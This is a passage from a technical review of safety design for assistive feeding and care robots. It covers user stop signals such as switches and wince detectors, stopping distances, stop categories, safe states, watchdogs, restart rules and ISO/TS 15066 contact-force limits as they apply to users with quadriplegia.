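The panic switch is the most useful model of these because it needed neither the user's voice nor the voice recogniser. DeVAR had an easier job than a modern feeding robot because it could bring a spoon, razor or wipe to the user's face only at the end of its reach, so the user was out of its way most of the time. A wheelchair-mounted or mobile arm lacks that protection.

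*VA/Stanford Rehabilitation Robotics R&D Program*, a retrospective on the 15 years of work that produced DeVAR, calls the interface the "one gateway" for everything the operator does and perceives. A fault there can block every command at once, as happened with FEAST. Researchers had to step in 18 times over six meals in two homes. Eight of these interventions involved the web page where users gave commands, and seven of those were for a recurring network fault that blocked commands until someone refreshed the page. A stop button on that page would probably have failed too. The FRIEND robots, which Grice and colleagues also reviewed, let users interrupt a motion through an on-screen interface, and the reviewers found no mention of other safety features.

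FEAST avoids this weakness with three physical buttons. The user can assign one to commands such as "I have finished my sip". The second is the user's stop button. It takes very little force to press, and the researchers attach it with Velcro within the user's immediate reach. The experimenter holds the third, which is also a stop button.

Jenamani and colleagues call both stop buttons emergency stops in their main text. In their safety appendix, they classify both as protective stops and reserve the arm's own emergency stop for the experimenter. An assessor should therefore check what a button does when pressed and who can press it, rather than rely on its label. A designer should call a cheek switch or a wince detector a run-stop, not an emergency stop, unless someone has assessed it against the relevant standard, ISO 13850.

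FEAST also lets users invent gestures, but uses them only as commands. The user names and describes a gesture, then records three to five examples of making it and three to five of not making it. A large language model writes a short program to detect the gesture, and the system tunes the program's settings to fit the examples. Jenamani and colleagues tested this on eight gestures, including nods, head tilts and triple blinks. The detectors reached an F1 score of 0.9, compared with 0.63 without this tuning. F1 combines missed gestures and false detections into one score, with a maximum of 1. If the two errors were equally common, a score of 0.9 would mean missing one gesture in ten.

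That is good enough for requesting a bite but poor for an emergency. Real users might also get worse results, because the gestures came from three people without impairments who were strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. The score also appears to come from the same examples used to develop the detectors.

Language models can also misinterpret a request to change the controls. The FEAST user with multiple sclerosis asked to end sips with the button, but the system also applied the change to the fork and the wiper. She noticed the error when she asked the robot how it was set up, and she needed several attempts to correct it. The software should not be able to reassign the stop signal, so that a user never discovers in an emergency that it has changed. The signal should also be the same movement throughout the meal, because the FEAST users often forgot from one day to the next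 which gesture the robot required.

Crossing out the movements used for commands can leave few or none for the stop signal. Grice and colleagues note that people with severe impairments often need all their available movements to operate their equipment. If none remain, the designer can reduce the number of commands to free one. If that isn't possible, one movement can serve as both a command and the stop signal. It should always mean "stop" while the arm is moving, and the robot should ignore it for a second or two after the arm comes to rest, so that a late stop does not start a new action.

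### Comparing what remains

For a user with a C4 injury who steers a cursor with head movements and wants to eat with the robot's help, the first list might contain speaking, blowing through a tube, nodding, looking at a target, opening the mouth, shrugging, pressing a cheek sideways and wincing. The user can't speak or blow for part of each bite, and opening the mouth can't serve as a stop signal because the user has to do it to eat. The robot's arm may block the eye tracker. Nodding would interfere with the cursor and is dangerous with a fork in the mouth. This leaves shrugging, pressing the cheek and wincing. Pressing the cheek needs care because it turns the head slightly, which could also move the cursor or push the mouth against the fork.

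The table compares the main types of signal for feeding. Its entries are starting judgements to check with the individual, not measured rates.

| Signal | Who can reach it | Speed | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at the chin, cheek, shoulder or foot | Anyone with one dependable movement there | Fast, a single press | Spasms; shifting in the chair | Switch or user has moved out of position |
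| Sip-and-puff (sucking or blowing on a tube) | People with good breath control and lip seal | Fast if the tube is already at the lips | Coughs | Food or fork in the mouth; tube out of reach |
| Voice | People with clear speech | A word, plus recognition time | Conversation; television | Full mouth; weak voice; waiting for the ventilator |
| Gaze | Many people, including some with locked-in syndrome | Slow if the user must hold their gaze on a target | Looking around the screen | Arm hides the eyes or the screen |
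| Muscle signals from skin electrodes | Some people whose muscles are too weak to move a limb | Potentially fast | Spasms; other uses of the same muscle | Electrodes shift; software needs retraining |
| Facial gesture, such as a wince | Many people who cannot speak or use their hands | Potentially fast | Smiles; disgust; chewing | Poor sensor fit; blocked camera |

A physical switch is the best first candidate for anyone who can work one, because it is simple and fast and the user can feel the press. Two recent feeding robots, FEAST and the one by Nanavati and colleagues, both give the user a button. The main weakness of a switch is that it must be placed where the user can reach it, so whoever seats the user should ask for a test press before every meal. Users who cannot press anything need other signals, which fail in more complicated ways. The wouse shows what testing can reveal about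 one of them.

### The wouse, a wince detector

Wincing is a good stop signal for people with quadriplegia because they can often still control the three muscles around the eyes and brows that it uses. People also wince naturally when something starts to hurt, so they might give the signal even without time to think. Electrodes could also detect a wince, but they usually need skin preparation and wiring, whereas the wouse, a wearable wince detector, goes on like a pair of glasses.

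The name comes from "wince mouse". Grice and colleagues fixed the inside of a wireless optical mouse to the left temple of a pair of safety goggles. The sensor that normally tracks movement across a desk instead detects when a wince pulls the skin beside the eye forward.

The software first discards any movement smaller than 2.5 units of the sensor's scale, which removes most of the small shifts of skin and goggles. It describes each remaining movement with five numbers: its size, its direction, and the number, combined size and average direction of movements in the previous 250 milliseconds. That window was a compromise, because longer ones recognised winces slightly better but responded more slowly. A *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups, then labels the movement "wincing" or "not wincing". If the label is "wincing", the software cuts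 the motors of the robot, a PR2, as if someone had pressed its physical run-stop.

In the first experiment, ten able-bodied people with an average age of 28 wore the goggles. They followed instructions from a computer to wince, nod, shake their head or act out one of six emotions. Each person received each of the nine instructions 30 times, in random order, for a total of 270 actions.

Only three of the ten people gave usable data. One person produced 77% of the recorded movements, and two produced none. Grice and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on the three people for whom the sensor worked, always testing on actions they had left out of training.

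| Training data | Winces detected | Other actions mistaken for winces |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 alone | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7.7% |
| Subject 9 alone | 29 of 30 (97%) | 12.3% |
| Subject 10 alone | 30 of 30 (100%) | 5.0% |
| All three pooled | 73 of 90 (81%) | 9.1% |

The separately trained classifiers together caught 80 of the 90 winces, seven more than the pooled classifier, and raised fewer false alarms. This supports training the device on each user. Even the perfect score should be treated with caution, because a device that misses 9% of winces would have about a 6% chance of catching 30 in a row.

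The 81% figure also leaves out the seven people whose skin movements the sensor barely registered. If the device had missed all of their winces, it would have caught about 73 of 300, or 24%. That assumption is pessimistic, but it is closer to the situation of someone putting on the goggles for the first time.

The second experiment tested the wouse during a task that disturbs the face. Able-bodied subjects stuck nine small squares of masking tape to the left side of their faces, then scraped them off by moving their heads against a tool that the robot held still. One of the five subjects withdrew after technical problems. For the other four, the scraping caused no false stops, although it pulled their skin and bumped the goggles. When each was then asked to wince clearly, the device detected two of the four winces.

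The two misses had different immediate causes. One subject's wince moved the skin enough for the goggles to detect, but the classifier labelled it "not wincing". The other subject's wince produced no movement above the threshold, even though the subject had adjusted the goggles beforehand until they responded to facial movements. The user should therefore test the actual stop signal before the meal, because goggles that respond to other movements can still miss it. The robot should not start unless it recognises the signal, and someone should repeat the test if the goggles move.

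Telling the user to wince again does not solve this problem, because a badly placed sensor misses the second wince for the same reason as the first. If misses were independent, a 19% chance of a miss each time would mean that both winces failed only 3.6% of the time (0.19 × 0.19). Suppose a device catches half of all winces across ten users. If its misses were random, two winces would stop the robot in 75% of attempts. If it caught every wince from five users and none from the others, two winces would still work only 50% of the time, and the five users it missed could not stop the robot however often they winced.

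Grice and colleagues proposed a new design to address the fitting problem. It fits over ordinary glasses and uses spring-loaded levers to hold the sensor 0.5 to 1.1 millimetres above the skin. They report no test results for this design and acknowledge that a mouse sensor may provide too little information. In that case, they suggest cameras aimed at the eyes and temples.

### False stops and missed stops

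Suppose a user makes 40 facial expressions and head movements during a meal. With the pooled classifier's false-alarm rate of 9.14%, the wouse would stop the robot without cause about 3.7 times (40 × 0.0914). If the errors were independent, only about 2% of meals would pass without a false stop. With the separate classifiers, the average would be 2.0 false stops for subject 10 and 4.9 for subject 9. Acted joy and disgust caused the most false alarms, probably because both raise the cheeks, so a cheerful meal with friends could bring more false stops than these averages. But the face-scraping test produced no false alarms, so the rate in real use might be much lower.

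A designer can reduce either kind of error by allowing more of the other. Grice and colleagues mention biasing the classifier towards detecting winces, which would catch more real ones but cause more false stops. Requiring two winces in a row would prevent most false stops, but with an 81% chance of detecting each wince, the robot would stop only 0.81 × 0.81 = 66% of the time, and it would stop later.

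A missed stop can injure the user, which is a reason to tolerate many false stops, but real emergencies are so rare that false stops can far outnumber them. If an emergency happened once every 100 meals, the wouse would produce about 366 false stops for every real emergency, and would still have a 19% chance of missing it. A caregiver who has to restart the robot several times at every meal may start doing so without looking, or stop using the goggles. Grice and colleagues mention that false stops can also cause dropped objects and minor injuries, and a robot that cuts its motors with a fork in someone's mouth could create a new hazard.

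They propose a "soft-stop", in which the sensitive signal would trigger a mild safety response without cutting the power, so the user could easily carry on after a false alarm. Because a soft-stop interrupts so little, users might also use it earlier, when a situation starts to look wrong. This seems the best use for a signal like the wince if the user can also press a switch. The wince could pause the arm, and the switch could trigger the full stop. Someone who can only wince would need a much more reliable detector than the one Grice and colleagues tested, or a supervisor nearby.

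### Stops that the user does not have to send

*WAFFLE* goes further than the soft-stop because the user does not need to signal deliberately. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses picks up head movement and chewing, and a microphone strapped to the throat picks up speech and swallowing. A small neural network uses the last second of this data to predict how many seconds remain until the user will want the next bite. Twice a second, the system sends the robot a "stop" command if the prediction is above a threshold and a "proceed" command otherwise.

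The user can choose how readily the robot advances, on a scale from 1 to 5. At the middle setting, the threshold is six seconds. If the user starts to chew or talk while the fork is approaching, the robot usually pauses and then continues when they finish. In the home trial, it also paused when one user sneezed.

The network learned from 14 people without impairments, six of whom controlled the feeding robot by holding down a button to bring the food closer and releasing it to stop. With the six-second threshold, the commands matched those six people's choices 67% of the time. A robot that always advanced would have matched them 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have matched them about 60% of the time. The researchers caution that this measure does not show whether the timing was appropriate, since several moments may suit the same bite. But when 15 other people without impairments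 ate alone with the system, all judged the timing appropriate.

A robot that times bites comfortably will not necessarily stop when the user needs it to. WAFFLE pauses when the user speaks, chews or makes large head movements, and continues when the user's head is still. It might therefore continue when a user freezes in fear as the fork approaches the wrong place, or is choking silently. The researchers suggest that the same sensors could one day detect spasms or choking, but the current network was trained only to predict bites.

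In the trial with those 15 people, the robot also stopped by mistake. People opened their mouths as the food arrived, and the movement made the robot halt just short of the mouth. Before the home trial, the researchers changed the software so that once the food is within 5 centimetres of the mouth, the robot completes the motion whatever the sensors indicate. This ended the false stops, but it also removed the automatic pause when the fork is closest to the face. How long the user goes without that pause depends on the robot's speed. At an assumed 10 centimetres per second, the last 5 centimetres take half a second, which is the time between two commands, while at 2.5 centimetres per second they take two seconds, during which the robot ignores about four commands.

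The home trial used the FEAST arm with the same safety features, including stop buttons for the user and the experimenter. Neither button depends on the bite-timing software, so both should still have worked during the last 5 centimetres. The two home users each ate six bites alone and six in company, and these 24 bites are too few to show how well the arrangement works in a rare emergency. One of the users has a C4–C6 injury and limited head and neck movement, and takes food inside his mouth. He could not rely on WAFFLE to detect a cough or a turn of the head in those last few centimetres. His own way to stop the robot was the button, which would help only if he could press it at that moment and the arm could stop in the distance left.

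## Deciding what the robot does after a stop, or when no signal comes

A stop signal takes effect only after several delays, and the arm keeps moving during all of them. The user has to notice the problem and decide to act, then operate the switch, and the signal has to reach the motors. Only then does the arm begin to slow down:

stopping distance = speed × (time to notice and decide + time to operate the switch + transmission time) + braking distance

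Suppose a fork approaches the user's mouth at 0.1 m/s. The user takes 1.0 s to notice and decide and 0.3 s to press the switch, and transmission takes 0.5 s. The fork travels 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 m, or 18 cm, before braking starts. Braking at an assumed 0.5 m/s² adds v²/2a, or another 1 cm, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. If the problem first becomes visible when the fork is 5 cm from the mouth, the fork arrives after 0.5 s, which is 1.3 s before the arm starts to brake.

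For the stop to work within those 5 cm, the fork has to approach more slowly than 5 / 1.8 = 2.8 cm/s. The limit depends heavily on the user, as these assumed delays show (braking distance left out):

| User's situation | Total delay | Travel at 10 cm/s | Fastest safe approach from 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, with a switch touching the cheek | 0.8 s | 8 cm | 6.3 cm/s |
| The example above | 1.8 s | 18 cm | 2.8 cm/s |
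| As above, but waiting 3 s for the ventilator before calling out | 4.8 s | 48 cm | 1.0 cm/s |

The last 5 cm of the approach to the mouth must take at least as long as the user's total delay. This adds little time to a meal. In a campus study by Nanavati and colleagues, six people each ate a meal with the feeding robot, and their median times per bite ranged from 1 minute to 2 minutes 26 seconds. Spending 1.8 seconds on the last 5 cm instead of 0.5 would lengthen a one-minute bite by about 2%, and spending 4.8 seconds would lengthen it by about 7%. Users can set that robot's speed near the mouth. The software should cap this setting at a value calculated from the user's measured delay, because a user who speeds up the approach may not realise that the stop button no longer works in time.

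The calculation assumes that the mouth stays still. If a spasm throws the head forward, the face can hit even a stationary fork. Safety engineers do not expect a stop button to handle such cases. *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a guide from the supplier Motor Control Warehouse, describes emergency stops as a "complementary protective measure", a backup to the primary means of reducing risk. The robot's low speed and low force have to protect the face when the stop comes too late.

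### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories that differ in how they handle power to the motors. This difference matters a lot when a robot arm is holding a cup or a fork.

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint then brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path. A full cup would probably spill, and a fork beside the lip could swing sideways. An arm without brakes would sink under its own weight.
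- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the arm to rest and then removes power. The fork stays on its path and the cup is less likely to spill. In *Protective stop and emergency stop*, part of the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the power goes off after about one second.
- **Category 2** also stops the arm under control but leaves the power on. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* adds that the arm keeps to its trajectory while stopping. It can then hold the cup steady and move again at once.

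*Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger, although category 2 looks best for a meal. It leaves the power on, so a faulty controller could move the arm again. Schneider Electric explains that the choice of category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. For a feeding robot, a reasonable division would be category 2 when the user pauses the meal, category 1 when someone presses the emergency stop, and category 0 when the control system has failed and can't be trusted to brake. The designer also needs to know whether the gripper keeps its grip without power.

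Run-stops on research robots vary more. Grice and colleagues list some that cut all power, some that brake every joint, and others that keep the motors supporting the arm's weight but otherwise let it move freely. They found almost no research on the effects of these differences.

### When standing still is the wrong response

All three categories aim to stop the arm, but a stopped arm may not be the *safe state*, the condition the robot should end in when something goes wrong. If a user's head jerks forward with a fork in the mouth, a rigid arm holds the fork in place as the head pushes against it. A cup that freezes while tilted at the lips keeps pouring. If the robot is lifting a leg to wash it, freezing leaves the leg in the air, and cutting power to an arm without brakes drops the leg. If the user is choking, an arm that stops in front of the face is in the way of the person trying to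 help.

Shaving is the best-documented case. *Assistive mobile manipulation for self-care tasks around the head* (Hawkins, Grice and colleagues, 2014) describes how Henry Evans shaved both sides of his face at home with a PR2 robot. The robot held an electric shaver at places he chose, and he moved his face against it. The robot withdrew the shaver if it detected forces that were wrong for shaving. Evans found the 54-minute process long and the interface unintuitive, but he felt safe and preferred the robot to a human caregiver.

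A published PR2 control program, *face_adls_manager.py*, from ROS (the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software), shows one way to build such a retreat. When the force on the tool exceeds 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, the program stops the current movement and sends the tool back to a set distance from the head. It ignores the user's movement commands while it prepares the retreat, but accepts them again as soon as it has sent the order, before the arm has finished moving. A stray press on an arrow button while the arm is still retreating would therefore cancel the retreat. A designer who copies this scheme should keep blocking movement commands until the tool has reached its safe distance, but leave the user's stop command active, as the program already does.

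Besides freezing, an arm can yield (let itself be pushed), retract, or finish the motion it has begun. None of these is right every time:

| Situation | Freeze | Yield | Retract | Finish the motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in the mouth, head jerks | Head hits a rigid fork | Usually best | May drag the fork against clenched teeth | Pushes the fork further in |
| Tilted cup at the lips | Keeps pouring | May tip further | Best if the cup turns upright first | Keeps pouring |
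| Razor pressed on the cheek | Blade stays on the skin | Less pressure, but blade stays | Usually best | Prolongs the contact |
| Leg in the air | Tolerable for a short time | Leg drops unless the motors carry its weight too | Good if it lowers the leg to where it was | Good if it ends on a support |
| User choking | Arm blocks the helper | Helper can push the arm aside | Usually best | Adds food or delay |

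An arm that yields when pushed is of limited use to a user who is alone. According to ROS Wiki's *Safety system*, a person can move a PR2's arm by hand when its controller stops. A caregiver could quickly move the arm away from the user's face, but most people with quadriplegia could push it only with their head. An arm can also yield actively, using controllers that follow the user's head during a spasm.

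*An Adaptable, Safe, and Portable Robot-Assisted Feeding System* (Gordon, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanical fallback for users who take food inside the mouth. The holder of the silicone utensil has a deliberate weak point that breaks under too much force, leaving only the silicone tip in the mouth. This works even if the computer has crashed, but a user without hand function might need help to remove the tip. At the time of writing, the utensil had never had to break during a transfer.

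Retracting has its own hazards because the arm keeps moving. One of the researchers who helped Nanavati and colleagues develop their robot has a C2 injury, and in his home the arm had to pass between a laptop, his mouth joystick and the stop button. He compared this to "threading a needle". If the retracting arm knocked the joystick away, he could be left unable to command the robot. The fork in this system moves in a straight line to and from the mouth, and retracting along the same line is a sensible default because the arm has just travelled it without obstruction.

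Retracting and finishing also need power, a working controller and usually working sensors, whereas freezing may need only brakes. The response should therefore depend on what has failed as well as on where the fork is. If the user presses stop and everything is working, the robot can back away and then remove power. If the force sensor has failed, the robot could not sense hitting something as it backed away, so stopping in place may be safer. Grice and colleagues report that the MASTER workstation already handled stopping as a sequence, with a button that started a chain of custom safety scripts.

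### What silence should mean

The user sends no signal for most of a meal, so the designer has to decide whether the robot may move during that time.

Under *press-to-stop*, the robot moves until the user signals. This takes the least effort, so it suits someone who tires quickly. A spasm that hits the switch only interrupts the meal. But the robot also keeps moving if the switch has slipped out of reach, or if a spasm holds the user's head away from it.

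Under *hold-to-run*, the robot moves only while the user keeps up a signal, as the six volunteers in *WAFFLE* did by holding down a button. If the user faints or the switch falls off, the arm stops. But keeping up the signal takes sustained effort. If each bite takes 10 seconds of pressing, a 30-bite meal takes five minutes of it, and a user who tires will keep letting go before the fork reaches the mouth. Spasms are a more serious problem because they can press a hand or head against the switch and keep the robot running just when it should stop. Hand-held controllers for industrial robots often use a three-position switch, which stops the robot if the operator either lets go or squeezes hard, but this requires finer control of finger force than many of these users have.

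An open mouth can serve as a hold-to-run signal. The robot that Gordon and colleagues describe pauses during an in-mouth transfer if the user closes their mouth or talks. The user has to open their mouth for the food anyway, so the signal takes no extra effort. But it cannot be the only condition for moving, because a cough also opens the mouth.

Under *confirm-before-each-step*, the robot makes one movement and then waits. By default, the robot by Nanavati and colleagues waits for the user at three points in each bite: after picking up the food, before moving to the mouth, and before withdrawing the fork. A 30-bite meal therefore needs 90 confirmations, plus the inputs for choosing the food. Each confirmation is brief, so a user who cannot hold a button down may still manage it, but a spasm can confirm a step by accident. Once the fork starts moving, no input again means "continue", so the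 user still needs a way to stop it.

Confirmations also slow down users who control their devices by mouth, because they cannot confirm while chewing or talking. In the campus study, the man with the C2 injury used a mouth joystick and had a median bite time of 1 minute 41 seconds. Four people who used a finger or stylus with the robot at the same speed setting took between 1 minute and 1 minute 15 seconds. The comparison is weak because it includes only one mouth-joystick user, but the delay at least adds little risk whenever the robot waits away from the face.

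Users can switch off each confirmation with an "auto-continue" setting. The robot then moves to the mouth once it detects a face at the expected distance. At home, reflections from the same man's forehead sometimes caused false detections, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. In some lighting he did not want the arm to approach by itself because he was worried about his eyes. If a user wants fewer confirmations, the one before the move to the mouth is the last to remove.

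Waiting to withdraw has the opposite risk, because the fork stays at the mouth. With auto-continue on, the robot moves away if its food detector finds the fork bare for three seconds, and waits if the detector's result is uncertain. A user who starts to cough with food still on the fork would have to signal the robot to move away. A time limit would cover this case. The ROS face-care program includes a slow retreat after 30 seconds without a command or noticeable contact, but the published version never activates it.

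A feeding robot could combine these schemes. It could wait for the user's confirmation before moving the fork toward them, slow down over the final stretch, keep a stop button active throughout, and retreat automatically if the user does nothing for too long.

### When equipment goes silent

A signal can also be missing because a cable has come out or a program has crashed. To handle this, ADA, the University of Washington feeding arm developed by Nanavati and colleagues, uses a program called a *watchdog*. It checks 60 times a second that, among other things, the force sensor and the stop button are connected and nobody has pressed the button. When the checks pass, it sends an "all clear" message to the rest of the system. If no "all clear" arrives for 0.5 seconds, or about 30 messages, the robot stops moving.

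Stopping the robot when an "all clear" message fails to arrive is safer than waiting for an alarm, because an alarm won't arrive if the program has crashed or the connection has broken. Gordon and colleagues add that putting all the checks in one program leaves engineers less code to verify by hand, and that every other part of the system then only has to block movement when there is no "all clear".

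An arm moving at 10 cm/s covers 5 cm within the half-second limit. A shorter limit would reduce this distance, but brief network delays would interrupt more meals. Gordon and colleagues report that a button press or a lost force sensor shuts down the robot's controllers immediately. An assessor should still measure the time from press to standstill, because a press that worked only by triggering the timeout would take up all 0.5 seconds of transmission time in the opening example.

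The watchdog detects whether the button is connected, but not whether the user can reach it. For people who could not move their heads, an experimenter sat beside the robot with a switch that cut its power. The watchdog therefore replaces a supervisor's monitoring of the equipment, but someone else still has to watch the user.

The user's phone or tablet needs similar protection. ADA's users pause the robot from a web page, and Nanavati and colleagues list failures of the network, the user's device and voice control among *off-nominal* events, meaning departures from the plan. The stop button bypasses the web page and should still work during all three failures. But if the phone disconnects while the fork is approaching, the user has lost one way of intervening, so a cautious design would pause the robot until the phone reconnects.

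By contrast, a robot using the wouse, the wince detector worn as goggles, keeps going when the connection is lost. A computer receives the goggles' signal and sends the robot a regular "heartbeat" message. If the heartbeat stops, the robot beeps and issues warnings, although Grice and colleagues note that it could run-stop instead. A user who is alone could do nothing about the warnings, so at home a lost heartbeat should stop the robot.

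The heartbeat also comes from the receiving computer, not the goggles. A mouse sensor reports only movement, so a dead sensor could look the same as a still face. A test wince before the meal would detect a sensor that had already failed, but not one that failed between bites. To catch that, the goggles would need to send their own regular message.

The ROS face-care program is weaker still. If force readings stop arriving for more than three seconds, it logs an error and lets the arm continue. The program needs those same readings to make the arm retreat at 10 newtons, so the user could lose this protection without knowing.

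### Starting again

After a pause, ADA's web page lets the user resume, go back, retry or steer the arm directly. Users should be able to undo their own pauses, because they would hesitate to stop the robot if every stop ended the meal or meant calling a caregiver.

Restarting after a full stop is harder. A category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. For a feeding robot, this might mean restarting the software and moving the arm back to its starting position, possibly from just in front of the user's face. Users may be unable to do this alone. Over the six campus meals, Nanavati and colleagues counted 24 interventions by researchers, with at least one in every meal. Nine involved the software, such as restarting code. Many of the 24 had nothing to do with a stop, but they show how often the system depended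 on someone who could get it going again.

Releasing the stop button should never start the arm. I3L's mobile robot does roughly that, because it resumes moving after losing contact with its operator. Grice and colleagues describe a better arrangement on a robotic lawnmower, where a person must press the stop button to reach the control panel, and the mower cannot start while the button is pressed. A feeding robot's resume command should also be harder to give by accident than its stop command, perhaps by requiring two different movements in sequence, because a false restart can push a fork into someone who is coughing, while a false stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds. The first movement after a restart should be slow and away from the face.

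Who may restart the robot should depend on why it stopped. If it stopped because the user coughed, the user is the right person to judge when the cough has passed. If it stopped because of an unexpected force, someone who can see the whole robot arm should check it before it moves again, since the user may not feel it pressing on a leg.

Sometimes nobody will come after a stop, and the stopped arm may block the screen, eye tracker or mouth joystick that the user needs to call for help. MASTER's intended users were to be alone for a few hours a day, so a stopped robot would have to remain safe for hours. A fork left in the mouth is unsafe immediately, and a raised leg or a robot part resting on numb skin becomes unsafe later. If the controller still works, the arm should back away and put down whatever it is holding before it powers off. The device for calling help needs its own power supply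 and a position that the arm cannot block, and the robot should send an alert by itself if a stop lasts more than a minute or two. An assessor can check this by stopping the robot at each stage of the task, leaving the arm where it ends up, and asking the user to call someone.

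## Limiting contact force when the user cannot pull away

If a feeding robot stops too late, its fork touches the user. The harm depends on how hard the fork presses, over how small an area and for how long. Safety engineers have set limits for this kind of contact, but for factory workers who can feel a robot press on them, say that it hurts and move away. Designers of feeding or washing robots can use the same method, but they have to check whether each limit is safe for a user who may be unable to do any of these things.

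### Where the limits come from

The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One of its modes, *power and force limiting*, allows the robot to touch a person as long as the contact stays below set limits. In 2025, most of the specification's content moved into a new edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the contact limits were included unchanged as Annex M. ISO (2025) labels that annex "informative", which means it is guidance, not a requirement.

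The limits distinguish two kinds of contact, defined in the public parts of ISO/TS 15066 that Certifico reproduces. In *transient* contact, the body part is free and "can recoil or retract" from the robot. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something else. A head between a fork and a headrest would be in quasi-static contact, as would a thigh between a robot arm and a wheelchair seat.

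Each region of the body has its own limit. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 65 newtons (N) for the face, about the weight of 6.6 kg, 130 N for the skull and forehead, and 110 N for the abdomen. For most regions, the limit doubles if the contact is transient and lasts less than half a second, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The limits for the face and skull do not double. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the example of a robot that may press with 280 N for the first half-second and 140 N after that. Pressure, which is force divided by contact area, is also limited. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the pressure limit matters for sharp-edged tools, while the force limit usually matters more for large or padded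 surfaces.

Most of these numbers come from a pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a small plunger against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded when the pressure became painful. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers who sponsored the project, explains that "tolerable" can mean either this pain threshold or the first sign of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. Later DGUV projects measured impacts directly to check limits that had come from a literature search and estimated factors. The numbers may therefore change. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a successor to ISO/TS 15066 that covers biomechanical thresholds and has been in development since June 2025.

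### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot cannot choose the force of a collision once it has begun, but its designer can choose the speed at which it begins. To convert one into the other, Zanella and colleagues follow ISO/TS 15066 in treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment the tissue has stored an energy of F²/2k, where F is the force and k is the stiffness of the tissue. Setting this equal to the energy that the collision puts into the tissue gives the highest permissible speed:

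v = F × √[(1/m_robot + 1/m_body) / k]

Here m_robot and m_body are the *effective* masses, the share of each mass that takes part in the collision. For the face, ISO/TS 15066 sets F at 65 N, k at 75 N per millimetre and m_body at 4.4 kg. Zanella and colleagues use a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, whose effective mass is 5.5 kg by the ISO method. These values give a speed limit of about 15 cm/s.

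That figure assumes that the head can recoil. If a headrest holds it in place, m_body becomes in effect infinite, the term 1/m_body disappears, and the limit falls to 10 cm/s. The same change has a much larger effect elsewhere on the body, because a clamped region also loses the doubled force limit. These approximate speeds for the Panda follow from the results of Zanella and colleagues:

| Body region | Brief contact, free to recoil | Held in place |
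|---|---|---|
| Face | 15 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| Neck | 136 cm/s | 29 cm/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 132 cm/s | 34 cm/s |
| Abdomen | 99 cm/s | 47 cm/s |
| Thigh and knee | 86 cm/s | 41 cm/s |

A fork needs stricter limits than those in the table. Zanella and colleagues note that the tabulated forces typically assume a contact area of no more than 1 cm², and that the permissible speed shrinks in proportion to the area. If four tines each touch 1 mm² of skin, the total area is 0.04 cm², so the force limit for the face would drop from 65 N to 2.6 N, and the speed limit for a head against a headrest from 10 cm/s to 0.4 cm/s. At that speed, the last 5 cm would take more than 12 seconds. This is a rough extrapolation, since ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and treats sharp contact as something to avoid entirely. Still, it suggests that a designer should first make the fork blunter, with rounded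 or silicone tips, or have food covering the tines when the fork arrives.

### What the limits take for granted

ISO intends its limits for "working adults" and does not claim that they suit a feeding robot. The 2025 edition excludes the healthcare of a person, aids for the physically impaired, service robots, and lifting or transporting people. ISO/TS 15066 also excludes non-industrial robots, though ISO notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots but excludes robots that are medical devices. A manufacturer therefore has to determine whether a feeding arm is a personal care robot or a medical device before relying on ISO 13482.

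The pain study needed people who could report pain. It could not have measured a threshold on the thigh of someone with a complete neck injury, because the plunger would never have hurt them. This may not matter much for a single short press. Zanella and colleagues point out that pain normally begins below the force that causes even mild injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a margin even if the person feels nothing. But that margin depends on the contact ending soon and on the person's tissue being as strong as a healthy adult's.

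The word "retract" in the definition of transient contact is a bigger problem. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) found that the specification defines the two kinds of contact inconsistently. In one place only clamping separates them, and in another duration counts as well. Devices that measure collision forces apply the limits by duration alone. If a robot squeezes someone against a surface and backs off within half a second, one reading permits twice as much force as the other. The paper also quotes a published guide that calls contact transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person "can withdraw or step out of the way" afterwards.

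A person in a wheelchair cannot step out of the way. For the abdomen, the force limit is 110 N if the contact is treated as clamping and 220 N if the body is treated as free to recoil. An assessor should use the lower limit for every part of the body that the user cannot move or that rests against something, which for many users means everything below the neck. ISO/TS 15066 already reasons this way about legs. It sets the effective mass of the thighs, knees and lower legs to the mass of the whole body because a standing worker's legs are not free to recoil. The same reasoning applies to an arm on an armrest or hips under a seat belt.

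### Why the same force can do more harm

If a robot arm stops against the thigh of a person with quadriplegia, the person cannot pull away, so the load lasts until somebody moves the arm. The same contact would be a brief bump for a factory worker, who can step back.

Skin can break down under sustained pressure that would never hurt in a short test. A pressure ulcer develops when the load cuts off the blood supply to the tissue, typically where a bone lies close to the surface, as at the hip or heel. People with normal sensation shift their weight before this happens, often without noticing. Someone who cannot feel the pressure gets no prompt to move and often could not move anyway. A force limit for numb skin therefore also needs a time limit, which the pain study does not provide. A sensible rule is to allow no steady pressure from contact that is not part of the task, such as the robot's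 elbow against the user's knee.

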